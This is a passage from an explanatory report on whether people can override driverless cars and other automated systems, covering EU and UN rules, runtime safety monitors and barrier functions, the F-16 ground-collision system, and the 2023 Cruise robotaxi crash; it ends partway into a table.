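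Both roles require training and qualifications. *Automated Driving Roles* notes that the department dropped a proposal to require a permit for each assistant and left manufacturers responsible for the assistants' qualifications, training and records. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that the department can also restrict a fleet's size, area, speed or the weather it operates in when public safety requires it. Such an order affects vehicles already in service but does not let an official control a particular manoeuvre.

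Rules elsewhere also differ most on remote driving. According to *Automated Driving Roles*, operators in Switzerland and remote staff in France can approve manoeuvres or give defined instructions, but do not drive. Florida and Utah recognise remote drivers, and the Netherlands allows them in licensed experiments. In Beijing, staff who monitor vehicles from a safety platform can take over when the platform, the vehicle or traffic conditions require it. The US federal regulator, NHTSA, is updating its voluntary guidance and may add a chapter on remote assistance. The comment period runs until July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

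### Rules that require override

Under UN Regulation 171, the driver must be able to override a Level 2 system at any time by steering, braking or accelerating. Some of these systems can initiate manoeuvres such as lane changes, and the regulation requires manufacturers to design them to follow national traffic rules when they do. When the driver initiates the manoeuvre, the system only assists.

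This is the reverse of the EU's rule for driverless vehicles, because the safety case for a Level 2 system relies on the driver to handle what the software cannot. Removing the override would therefore remove part of the safety system.

Article 14 of the AI Act applies this idea to AI systems that EU law classifies as high-risk, such as software for sorting job applications. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state. Organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

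The AI Act of 2024 was due to apply to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products, including many medical devices, from 2 August 2027. The EU has since postponed both dates through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. A headline in ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that this law has entered into force. The legislative drafts moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, so on that timetable Article 14 does not yet bind providers.

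Article 14 does not apply directly to driverless cars, because the AI Act leaves vehicles to the EU's type-approval law. However, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. The two approaches are compatible if a stop request counts as sufficient human control, but they conflict if effective oversight requires the power to replace any action the car takes, which the operator of a driverless vehicle does not have.

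Two other industries also limit manual control. In US nuclear plants, the engineering standard IEEE 603 requires the system to complete a protective action, such as inserting the control rods, once it starts. An operator must then act deliberately to return the system to normal. Operators must also be able to start protective actions by hand. As with the EU's driverless vehicles, people can therefore trigger the safe response more easily than they can cancel it. For drones that fly beyond the operator's line of sight, the US Federal Aviation Administration proposed in August 2025 that automation fly the aircraft while people supervise through simplified commands, without conventional manual flight controls.

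### The evidence covers only the approved controller

One argument for barring intervention is that a manufacturer's tests cover the controller but not what a person might do with it. A person who steers a driverless car around an obstacle and then returns control may leave the car where the controller would never have put it, such as at an angle halfway across a lane marking. The controller's record is weak evidence of how well it drives from there.

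Intervention can also make a good system worse. Suppose the software is about to cause harm in 100 of every million situations, and a person watching it prevents half of these harms. The person also intervenes needlessly in one of every 1,000 situations, and one in ten of these interventions causes harm. Over a million situations, the person prevents 50 harms and causes about 100. If the software were ten times worse, the person would prevent 500 harms and still cause about 100. The case for barring intervention therefore gets stronger as the software improves.

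But the result also depends on the kind of intervention. If the person could only request a stop, perhaps only one in 100 needless interventions would cause harm, or 10 harms per million situations. Such requests would be worthwhile even if they prevented only 20 of the 100 harms. The EU's standstill rule and 6 km/h limit likewise reduce the harm from a mistaken intervention.

Manufacturers can also gather evidence about interventions in advance. The EU's operator roles exist only "where applicable to the ADS safety concept", and the manufacturer must document when the vehicle signals an operator for help and how the two interact. An approval authority can then assess the vehicle and the operator together. The argument therefore justifies banning untested interventions, but not all interventions.

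The case for restricting human intervention is weakest when the software is operating outside the conditions it was tested in. If a car drives into a construction zone without recognising it, its approval may not cover the situation. A person who stops the car would be replacing one untested action with another, and stopping is probably safer than continuing unless traffic is approaching fast from behind.

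### Two controllers can conflict

When a person and a controller act at the same time, their actions can each be sensible but dangerous in combination. If the controller steers left around debris while the person steers right, the two inputs may cancel out and send the car straight into the debris. The controller may also treat the person's steering as a disturbance, like a gust of wind, and counteract it.

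Someone wearing an automated insulin pump, with glucose at 14 mmol/L, may inject 4 units with a syringe because the pump seems slow. If the injection is not recorded in the pump, the pump may also deliver 4 units. Either dose might be right on its own, but together they could lower glucose to a dangerous level.

Engineers can avoid the conflict and still allow intervention by deciding in advance whether the person or the system has the final say at any moment. In a Level 2 car, the driver's input overrides the system's. Dual-mode vehicles change modes only at a standstill. Under the amended EU rules, the driver regains control of steering and speed when valet parking ends, with no continuous control assistance active.

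Under the October proposals from Canada and its partners, the ADS would instead reduce its control gradually as the driver takes over, and could increase it again if the vehicle began to respond unsafely. This avoids a sudden gap in control but creates a few seconds of shared control, the risk raised in the argument. Testing is needed to determine whether this is safer than switching control all at once.

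The risk of conflict does not settle who should have priority either. If a pump's sensor reads too high, the wearer is right to cancel a dose based on that reading. A rule that always gave the controller priority would prevent the conflict without correcting the error.

### People may lack time or information

A right to intervene offers almost no protection when a collision is only a second or two away. At 50 km/h, a car reaches a pedestrian 20 metres ahead in 1.4 seconds. A driver who is already watching might brake in that time, but a passenger who has to look up from a phone probably could not.

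Lack of information can be more dangerous than lack of time, because people may confidently do the wrong thing. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, emergency cooling pumps started automatically. Operators reduced the flow because they believed, from an instrument reading, that the system held too much water, but the reactor was losing coolant through a stuck valve. Part of the core melted. Requiring protective actions to run to completion makes this kind of mistake harder.

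Legal scholar and data scientist Ben Green makes a similar point about laws that require override. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies and found that they relied on people for tasks that research suggests they do badly, such as judging when an algorithm is wrong. He argues that these policies can also give governments a reason to adopt flawed algorithms, since a person is supposedly there to catch the errors.

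Green's evidence comes from public decisions, such as in courts and welfare offices, so it does not show how well a driver brakes or a patient corrects a dose. A driver often learns at once whether braking helped, whereas a judge may never learn whether a risk score was wrong. But his proposed remedy, under which an agency would have to show that an algorithm is suitable and that people can perform the proposed oversight before using it, applies more widely. Article 14 requires "effective" oversight, but a provider could supply a stop button and training without measuring how often overseers catch errors. By the same standard, a regulator that bars people from intervening should require evidence that the automatic fallback does better than people would.

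The argument is also weaker when people have time to decide. An operator who confirms a manoeuvre for a stationary vehicle can study the scene, and the EU requires cameras that show a remote operator the vehicle's interior and surroundings. A person wearing a pump often has several minutes to decide. A rule that bars intervention because people react slowly should therefore cover emergency braking but not these slower decisions.

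### Responsibility can become unclear

If a car crashes after adapting a lane suggestion from a remote assistant, either the assistant or the software may be at fault. If the rules bar people from intervening, fewer people can be blamed, which should make it easier to hold the manufacturer responsible.

Lawmakers can also assign responsibility without barring anything. Germany treats a remote driver as the driver for as long as they control the vehicle. The EU's valet-parking rules make the manufacturer alone responsible for meeting the technical requirements, even if another company operates the system. Texas treats the engaged ADS as the vehicle's operator but generally sends traffic citations to the owner, according to *Automated Driving Roles*.

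In the EU, a driverless vehicle must log when someone activates or deactivates the automated driving system, when it asks a remote operator for help, and what the operator sends back. Timestamps only have to be accurate to within one second, which could matter in a crash that develops faster than that. If several events share a timestamp, the log must still show their order.

Such records do not guarantee a fair judgement. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how blame for a failure in an automated system can fall on a person who had little control over it. She takes the term from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her version, the person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. Her examples include the operators at Three Mile Island and the pilots of Air France Flight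 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected.

Elish's account is a stronger objection to override that exists only in name than to intervention in general. A person who has an override button without the time or information to use it is easy to blame. Newer technology may increase this risk. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan told the UN working group in October that when a single AI model handles everything from perception to decisions, investigators may struggle to reproduce a failure or find its root cause. If nobody can explain what the software did, the person's failure to stop it may be the easiest fault to prove.

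Barring intervention removes this danger only if the law also makes someone else answerable. The UK's approach protects users-in-charge from prosecution for the manner of driving and makes the authorised entity responsible. That protection has exceptions, and its value will depend on how much time a transition demand gives them to take over.

### Failures that only people notice

The main reply to all four arguments is that software cannot ask for help with a problem it has not detected. The EU requires an ADS to detect and respond to roadworks and to police officers directing traffic. If it fails to detect either, a passenger or road worker may be the only person who knows that the car is going the wrong way.

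The same is true of some medical failures. A person whose glucose is falling may feel shaky and confused while a faulty sensor shows a normal reading. The wearer can notice a problem that the pump can't detect, and usually has enough time to suspend insulin delivery and eat some sugar. This is a strong case for requiring an override. Emergency braking is the opposite case, because the car's sensors may detect the danger first and no person can act in time.

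A car that misses a road closure is a case between these two. The passenger may see the cones several seconds ahead, which is enough time to press a stop button but perhaps not to climb into the driver's seat and steer safely. A right to stop the car lets passengers act on what they see and leaves the driving to the software. But passengers may be asleep, may panic or may stop the car as a prank, and a delivery vehicle may have nobody on board. The car must also identify a safe place to stop, which is difficult if its software has already interpreted the road wrongly.

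People outside the vehicle have less clear rights. A police officer can direct the car by hand signals, but only if the software recognises them or a remote operator sees them. For tow-truck drivers and others who clear the road after an incident, *Automated Driving Roles* found no legal framework setting out who may direct, move, disable or tow an automated vehicle. For now, these workers follow the procedures of the company that runs the vehicle.

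## Runtime monitors that check the controller and can overrule it

Where the rules bar people from steering or braking a moving driverless car, its own software has to correct a bad manoeuvre, and manufacturers can give part of this job to a runtime monitor. A regulator can approve the monitor together with the controller, so engineers can test the monitor's overrides before release, including how the controller drives after it regains control. A monitor can also act within a fraction of a second, faster than a passenger can.

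Monitors also make software updates easier. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial for control engineers, that engineers don't have to verify the monitor again when the controller changes, because the monitor assumes nothing about how the controller works. A company that retrains its driving network every six weeks could keep the same monitor for years. This helps only with the dangers the monitor covers, and Hobbs and colleagues still recommend having some confidence in the controller itself.

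### A complex controller with a simple backup

The basic design is called Simplex, and engineers call the broader family of such designs run-time assurance. A complex controller, such as a neural network, drives the car. A backup controller can do much less, perhaps only brake in its lane, but is simple enough for engineers to verify thoroughly. A monitor tracks the car's state and the complex controller's proposed actions, and a switching rule determines which controller's commands reach the brakes and steering.

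Many times a second, the monitor calculates where the proposed action would leave the car a moment later and checks whether the backup could still keep the car safe from there. If so, the proposed action goes ahead. Otherwise, the backup takes over immediately, while it can still keep the car safe. An action that looks harmless, such as holding a steady speed, fails this check if it would use up the last of the stopping distance.

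Engineers can compute the safe states in advance and store them, which leaves little to compute on the road but becomes impractical for complicated systems. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre at each check. This works better when the surroundings change, but the prediction gets less accurate the further ahead it runs.

The switching rule must also specify when the complex controller regains control. If this happens as soon as the danger ends, the car may brake, accelerate towards the same obstacle and brake again. A latched design avoids this by leaving the backup in charge until the car meets a set condition, such as stopping or being checked by a person.

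### The last moment to brake

Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle. Let d be the distance to it, v the car's speed, τ the delay before the brakes respond and b the deceleration they can achieve. The car's margin of safety is

h = d − vτ − v²/(2b)

The second term is the distance the car covers during the delay, and the third is the distance it needs to stop. The safe set is all states in which h ≥ 0. At 15 m/s (54 km/h), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 4 m/s², the car travels 7.5 metres before the brakes respond and another 28.1 metres while braking. The monitor must therefore act when the obstacle is 35.6 metres away.

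A car 20 metres from the obstacle at that speed is already outside the safe set, because even if it brakes at once, it will hit the obstacle at about 11 m/s. A monitor that checked only for collisions, or for a fixed minimum distance, could miss this.

The real threshold is somewhat higher. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car travels 1.5 metres between checks, so the monitor has to act by 37.1 metres. If the controller might be accelerating the car at 2 m/s² during the delay, the car needs 39.8 metres to stop, not counting the 1.5 metres between checks.

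The calculation also depends on its assumptions about the car and the road. On a wet road where the brakes achieve only 2 m/s², the car needs 63.8 metres to stop. A monitor that still assumed 4 m/s² would brake at 35.6 metres, and the car would hit the obstacle at more than 10 m/s, even though the mathematical proof is correct for the braking it assumes.

### Intervening gradually

Simplex waits until the margin is almost gone and then brakes as hard as it can, which is unpleasant for passengers and may surprise the driver behind. A barrier function lets the monitor start earlier and more gently. It requires that

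dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is a function that equals zero when h is zero and rises as h rises. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, must shrink more slowly as it gets smaller, and may not shrink at all once it reaches zero. In the simplest case, α(h) = γh for some constant γ. The condition then implies h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt), so a margin that starts above zero never falls below it.

To apply this to the car, engineers can measure the remaining distance from the moment the brakes respond, which removes the delay from the calculation. That distance falls at a rate of v, and the speed changes at the commanded acceleration u, so dh/dt = −v − vu/b. Putting this into the condition and rearranging gives

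u ≤ b(γh/v − 1)

For a car travelling at 15 m/s with γ = 0.5 per second, the limits are as follows.

| Distance to obstacle | Margin h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 95.6 m | 60 m | 4 m/s² |
| 65.6 m | 30 m | 0 |
| 50.6 m | 15 m | −2 m/s² (gentle braking) |
| 35.6 m | 0 | −4 m/s² (full braking) |

A safety filter then picks the permitted action closest to the one the controller proposed. At 50.6 metres, if the controller proposes accelerating at 1 m/s², the filter brakes at 2 m/s² instead, but it leaves a proposal to brake at 3 m/s² unchanged. When the car can steer as well as brake, u becomes a list of numbers, and the filter minimises ‖u − u_proposed‖² among the actions that meet the condition. For many systems this is a quadratic programme, a standard type of problem that a computer can solve at every step.

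The filter works only if at least one permitted action always exists. In this example, full braking is such an action because it makes dh/dt zero, which satisfies the condition whenever h is zero or more. For a more complex system, finding a function h with this property is the hard part of the design.

Engineers must also choose γ. With γ = 2, the car could keep accelerating until it was 43.1 metres from the obstacle, and would then have only 7.5 metres in which to go from no braking to full braking. A lower γ gives a smoother ride but makes the filter intervene in many situations the controller would have handled by itself.

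The closest permitted action is not always a good one. For example, braking may cause a rear-end collision if a truck is following closely, and the filter does not account for the truck unless engineers have written a constraint for it.

### When the car misreads the scene

The guarantee depends on the distance d, which comes from the car's sensors and perception software. If the software fails to recognise a barrier across a closed lane, the monitor has no distance to put into the formula and lets the car drive on.

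A collision monitor would also allow some dangerous behaviour, such as passing a stopped school bus without touching anything. In December 2025, a US regulator disclosed a Waymo recall over software that could let cars pass stopped school buses (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, *Assured Autonomy*, 2026). Engineers could add a rule about school buses, but the monitor would then need software that recognises a bus and its signals.

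Other monitors therefore check the perception software, often by looking for inputs unlike its training data. One common method uses an autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress images and reconstruct them. It usually reconstructs familiar kinds of images well, so a large error suggests the scene is unfamiliar.

These detectors have no guarantee comparable to the barrier's. An equation can relate braking to distance, but nobody can write one that predicts which images will make a network fail. The software may misread a scene that looks ordinary, yet handle an unfamiliar billboard without trouble. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) describes such detectors as heuristics and cites a proof that in several settings no algorithm can reliably learn to detect unfamiliar inputs.

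Their own method gives a weaker, statistical assurance. Engineers record runs in which perception fails and note the detector's score at each failure. They set the alarm threshold low enough to catch all but a chosen share of those failures. The probability of missing a new failure is at most that share plus 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of recorded failures.

Sinha and his co-authors tested this on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. They trained its vision network on 40,000 images taken on clear mornings, then exposed it to rain, snow and darkness. The fallback was to brake to a stop. After calibrating the detector on 100 runs, they tested it on 900 more. The share of missed failures stayed within the predicted limit at every setting, and false alarms were close to zero even with a limit as low as 5%. With the limit at 10%, no aircraft left the runway, and more than 80% of those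 the monitor stopped would otherwise have failed.

A 5% limit on missed failures is far too loose for a vehicle fleet, but engineers would need at least 1,000 recorded failures to guarantee that the monitor misses no more than one in 1,000. The guarantee also holds only if road conditions match those of the calibration runs, so it is weakest in the new situations that cause the most concern.

A monitor can instead track the controller's internal activity. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes a "watchdog" that predicts a neural network's performance from the activity of its internal units. The network had learned in simulation to steer a small satellite so that a sensor pointed within 30 degrees of its target and at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. When the team applied the watchdog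 to data from orbit, the predicted performance began to fall at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes before the satellite stopped meeting the pointing requirement at about 1,250 seconds.

The watchdog also measured how unusual the situation was, and that score stayed low throughout. A detector of unfamiliar inputs would probably have given no warning, which is a reason to monitor expected performance as well. But this was a single event, so it doesn't show how often the watchdog would raise false alarms. The failure was also mild, since the network had correctly turned away from its target to avoid the Sun. In a car, warnings would have to come within seconds.

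### Keeping a fallback available

An alarm is useful only if the system can still do something safe when it sounds. Sinha and his co-authors give the example of a delivery drone that lands if its vision fails. Landing in a field is safe, but if the drone is above a busy road when the alarm sounds, it may be unable to reach a safe landing place, no matter how good its detector is.

Their controller therefore plans two paths at every step, one that continues the mission and one that reaches a safe state without using vision. Both paths must begin with the same action, so that if vision fails after that action, the drone can follow the fallback path it has already planned.

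In simulation, the drone slowed down before the road and crossed only when it had a fallback path to the far side. A comparison drone that looked for a fallback only after its vision failed came down on the road. By the same logic, a driverless car should not enter a railway crossing unless it could clear the tracks even if its cameras failed halfway across.

This makes normal operation slower, because the system has to give up some efficient actions to keep its backup available. Engineers also cannot simply add a monitor to a finished controller if that controller may drive into places where the backup does not work. The usual backup for a car is to stop, and deciding where and how to stop is a large problem in itself.

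### The ground-collision system on the F-16

The longest record of a monitor taking control comes from fighter aircraft. F-16 pilots sometimes fly an undamaged jet into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious from high acceleration. The Air Force Research Laboratory article *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. In late 2014, the US Air Force began installing such a monitor, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), on F-16s with digital flight computers.

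Auto GCAS follows the Simplex design, with a human pilot as the complex controller. It continually predicts the path the jet would take if it began a recovery now and compares that path with a digital terrain map. If the path is about to meet the terrain, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, then returns control to the pilot once the jet will clear the ground.

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out during a turn at nearly 9 g over Arizona. The jet dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. Warnings sounded in the cockpit and the instructor shouted over the radio, but both relied on the student to act, and he could not respond. The jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

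The designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to getting pilots to accept the system. The system must not act during aerial refuelling or landing, or when a part it depends on has failed. The pilot can interrupt a recovery or switch the system off.

Researchers in 1995 studied how late the system should act by having pilots dive towards the ground and begin a recovery when they became uncomfortable. From the results, the designers chose a limit of 1.5 seconds before the last moment a recovery could succeed. An alert pilot would have pulled up by then, so an automatic recovery after that point should not be a nuisance.

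Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, credit the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) with saving 13 pilots in 12 F-16s. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, gives the same count in *Auto GCAS*. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the system can prevent 98% of such ground collisions. That source gives a count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, which is apparently older.

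These figures come from organisations that helped develop the system, and a count of saves leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent. They are still plausible. From 1992 to 2004, the Air Force had 34 F-16 crashes of this kind, with 24 deaths, according to testers quoted by DefenceTalk. That is about 2.6 crashes a year. The fleet's size and the way it flies have changed since, so comparing the two periods would not give a reliable estimate of the reduction in crashes.

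The F-16 is also an easier case than a car. Auto GCAS uses no machine learning, it has a stored map of the terrain it must avoid, and the sky above the jet is usually empty, so one simple manoeuvre works almost every time. A car has to detect most hazards as it drives, and stopping in a freeway lane can create a new hazard.

### Flight tests of barrier functions

Barrier functions have a much shorter record in aircraft. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports flight tests from September 2024 on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 modified for research. The team believes these were the first flights to use barrier functions on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft.

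The team did not use the closest-action filter, because the calculations it needs are heavy for a model as complex as an aircraft's. Their software, called Guardrails, mixes the pilot's command with that of a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn:

u = (1 − λ)u_pilot + λu_backup, with λ = e^(−βh) for h ≥ 0

Here h is the smallest margin the jet would have if it started the backup turn now, and β is a constant that sets how late the backup takes effect. λ is close to zero when the jet is far from any limit, so the pilot flies normally, and it reaches one at the limit, where the backup has full control.

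Over five flights and 14 test points, a human pilot tried to break the limits. In one test, the software had to keep the jet between 18,700 and 22,700 feet. In others, it had to keep the jet out of a restricted area, sometimes while enforcing a minimum altitude and limits on acceleration. The jet stayed within its altitude and area limits in the tests the team describes, even when the pilot turned hard towards the restricted area.

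The jet's measured acceleration did exceed the limits, which were 0.2 g and 4 g in one test, by a fraction of a g. This happened because the software only capped the command for these limits, and the jet's real response was more complicated than the team's simple model. The team could have prevented this by setting the cap a little inside the limit.

The jet also bobbed up and down near the altitude limits while the pilot kept pushing against them, and the software began to act earlier than necessary near the minimum altitude. Giving the backup more authority would have reduced the bobbing, but the team wanted the pilot to keep some control. A driverless car has no pilot who needs to keep control, so its designers would be freer to give the backup more authority.

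The tests are good evidence that the method can keep a fast, complex machine within known limits while someone is trying to exceed them. Because those limits were altitudes, accelerations and map coordinates, the tests provide no evidence about perception. The pilot was human in every test, although the team designed Guardrails to supervise AI pilots too.

### False alarms and missed failures

Even a very low false-alarm rate can cause trouble when a monitor checks constantly. Suppose a monitor checks ten times a second and gives a false alarm once in a million checks. It makes 36,000 checks an hour, so each vehicle has a false alarm about once every 28 hours of driving. A fleet with 3,000 vehicles on the road would have 108 an hour.

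To reach one false alarm a day across the fleet, the monitor could err only once in about 2.6 billion checks. Tests before release are unlikely to measure a rate that low, so companies have to keep counting alarms in service.

Real danger is much rarer than false alarms. If each vehicle meets a situation that needs the monitor once in 10,000 hours, the fleet meets 0.3 such situations an hour. Even if the monitor catches 99% of them, fewer than one alarm in 300 is genuine. Whether the monitor is worth having depends on how it responds to an alarm. If more than about one false alarm in 360 caused a crash as serious as those the monitor prevents, the fleet would be safer without it. Sudden hard braking on a busy freeway might cause crashes at close to that rate, but easing off the accelerator probably would not.

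Engineers can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but the monitor then misses more real failures. They can also require several alarms in a row. Requiring three would almost eliminate false alarms if errors at successive checks were unrelated, but a misleading shadow may last for many checks, so the benefit is usually smaller. Waiting for the third alarm also adds 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 15 m/s travels 3 metres.

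A delay in emergency braking can be fatal. In 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber had programmed the car to wait one second after detecting a hazard before emergency braking, because the company was concerned about false alarms.

The right balance between false alarms and missed dangers depends on how much harm each does. A lift door that reopens for a shadow does almost no harm, so its designers accept many false alarms to avoid trapping someone. An F-16 that pulls up without reason may ruin a mission. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, leaving them with no protection. Passengers in a driverless taxi cannot switch off its monitor, but the company can make the monitor less sensitive if it receives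 complaints about sudden stops.

### Keeping the monitor independent

A monitor adds little protection if it fails at the same time as the controller. Suppose the controller mishandles one hazard in 1,000 and the monitor misses one in 100. If their failures are unrelated, both fail on one hazard in 100,000. But if one in ten of the controller's failures comes from a fault that also blinds the monitor, such as a dirty camera they share, both fail on about one hazard in 9,000, roughly 11 times as often.

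Separate sensors help most when they fail for different reasons. Radar can detect a stationary truck that a camera misses in glare, but a second camera beside the first may miss it too. A separate computer and power supply protect against hardware faults. Separate software helps less if its neural network was trained on the same data as the controller's, because both networks may misread the same unusual road layout.

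A monitor can rarely be completely independent of the controller. A monitor for closed lanes has to recognise closed lanes, which is the task the controller may have failed at. It could use simpler evidence, such as a radar echo from a barrier or a list of planned roadworks, but cones return weak echoes and lists go out of date. Monitors are therefore likely to be best at preventing collisions with solid objects and worst where safety depends on understanding the scene.

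The monitor can also have incorrect data about its own state. If an F-16's navigation unit misreported which way was up, Auto GCAS could roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore continually checks its hardware and software. Other monitors check that each component keeps sending a regular signal and that its readings fall within a plausible range.

Engineers call the wider problem "who checks the checker?" A second monitor added to check the first would need checking too. Engineers usually keep the monitor and backup simple enough that they can prove both work, or at least test them thoroughly. Each addition also gives the system more parts that can fail and more ways for an attacker to get in, so the 2022 tutorial advises against a monitor where a simple controller could do the whole job.

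Monitors can also conflict with each other. An aircraft may have one that prevents collisions with the ground and another that keeps it out of restricted airspace, and escaping one danger may lead it into the other. Engineers can rank the dangers in advance, as a pilot would, or build a single monitor that considers them together. A combined monitor can find better manoeuvres but costs more to develop.

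An F-16 can safely switch off a faulty monitor because a pilot is still flying. A driverless car has nobody on board to take the monitor's place, so it has to treat a monitor failure as a reason to end the trip.

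## Automatic fallback when no person takes over

In a minimal risk manoeuvre, a driverless car must choose a place to stop, get there with whatever equipment still works, and stay there until it is safe to move. Nobody on board can correct a bad choice, so the manoeuvre needs as much testing as ordinary driving.

### From trigger to restart

Under the European Commission's rules, the car must start the fallback manoeuvre when it reaches the edge of its operational design domain, when a failure leaves it unable to drive, or when it crashes. A passenger or operator can also request the manoeuvre. A minor fault requires only a safe response, such as driving on more slowly. The car must also anticipate the end of its domain. For example, a car not designed for fog should leave the motorway while the fog is still thin.

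The fallback can also trigger by mistake. For valet parking, the European Commission's 2026 amendment lets a car continue if a brief positioning error made it seem to have left its permitted area. Damage or recognised misuse must lead straight to a stop.

The car then brakes to a standstill in the "safest possible place", given the traffic and the road. The rules do not rank the possible places. Under the rules, the car should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s² unless it has a severe failure. At that rate, a car travelling at 105 km/h stops in about 7 seconds and 106 metres.

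The braking limit protects the traffic behind. Suppose another car is following one second behind, a gap of 29 metres, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the driverless car brakes at 4 m/s², the gap shrinks to about 16 metres and the cars do not collide. If it brakes at 8 m/s², the following driver would need a gap of 61 metres to stop in time, so the cars collide.

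During the manoeuvre, the car must warn its occupants and other road users, for example with its hazard lights. If the fault affects the brakes or steering, the car must plan the manoeuvre within its remaining braking and steering ability.

Before the car restarts, its own checks or an operator must confirm that the cause of the stop is gone and, after a crash, that the car is in a safe state. Self-checks are good at finding a failed sensor or low brake pressure, but they are much less useful when the equipment works and the software's interpretation of what happened is wrong.

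### The UN's "mitigated risk condition"

The UN's term for the stopped state is a weaker claim than the EU's. The word "minimal" in the EU's term implies that the car has reached the least dangerous state available, which is hard to prove on a real road.

The UN regulations do not specify where the car should stop. GlobalAutoRegs summarises proposed guidance under which the car should be fully stopped with its parking brake on. The examples include stopping in the lane, on the shoulder, after leaving the highway or in the nearest parking spot. A car standing in a motorway lane could therefore satisfy the guidance.

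This also affects what manufacturers must tell regulators. The rationale for a proposed change to the reporting rules, SAE's *ADS* (2026), states that manufacturers must report any car that fails to reach the condition when it needs to, but need not report one that reaches it in an unsafe place or comes into conflict with other traffic on the way. A company could therefore have many cars stop in live lanes without a reportable failure of this kind.

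### Where stopping is dangerous

A stationary car in a fast lane is safe only if every approaching driver sees it in time. At 105 km/h, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 115 metres to stop. On a wet road that allows only 3 m/s², the distance is 186 metres, which is further than the driver can see on many bends. Passengers may also be in more danger if they get out.

A car stopped on a railway crossing may have very little time to move. US rules require active warning signals to start at least 20 seconds before a train arrives, and a remote assistant might use much of that time understanding the scene. The standard advice to human drivers trapped between the barriers is to drive through them, but a car that treats a barrier as an obstacle it must never touch would stay on the tracks.

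At a fire, the car's occupants may be safe while the car blocks a fire engine or sits on a hose. The best action may be to follow a firefighter's instructions to reverse or mount the kerb. This is difficult for software that has already determined that it cannot continue.

An immediate stop in the lane is simple to verify and works even if the car can no longer detect the road, when every extra second of driving adds danger. It is a reasonable last resort, but a poor response to faults that leave the car able to drive.

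### The Cruise crash of October 2023

The best-known failure of a fallback happened in San Francisco on the evening of 2 October 2023. A human-driven Nissan hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her before stopping. It then tried to pull over, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

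The engineering firm Exponent, which investigated the software for an inquiry that Cruise commissioned, found that the car had detected the collision but wrongly classified it as a side impact. Cruise had programmed its cars to clear the lane after certain minor collisions, so the car pulled over. A camera on its left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected her legs only briefly and did not classify or track them. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

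Cruise recalled 950 cars the following month and changed the software so that a car would stay where it was after a collision like this one.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which led the commissioned inquiry, reported that Cruise employees tried to show officials the full video, but connection problems interrupted it in some meetings, and the employees did not mention the dragging. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude toward regulators, but did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive them.

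California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented information about them. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and paid a $500,000 fine under an agreement that deferred prosecution. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

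The part of the system meant to reduce risk may have caused the woman's worst injuries. Pulling over is often right after a side-swipe, but the car has to diagnose the crash correctly first. The European rules would not clearly have prevented this. Under them, a car that has crashed must aim to stop and perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, and it must be checked before "normal operation" resumes. The rules do not expressly require the car to make sure nobody is underneath before it moves to the side of the road.

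A stricter rule would keep the car still after any collision until someone had checked around and beneath it. A minute's wait on a city street is a minor inconvenience compared with the harm it could prevent, but waiting on a freeway could cause a second crash, so one fixed response is unlikely to suit both.

### Redundancy that lets a car keep moving

A car must still be able to brake, steer and follow the road after a fault to stop somewhere safer than its own lane. In an ordinary car, the driver provides much of this backup.

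| Function | Backup in a typical car with a driver | What a driverless car needs |
|---|---|---|
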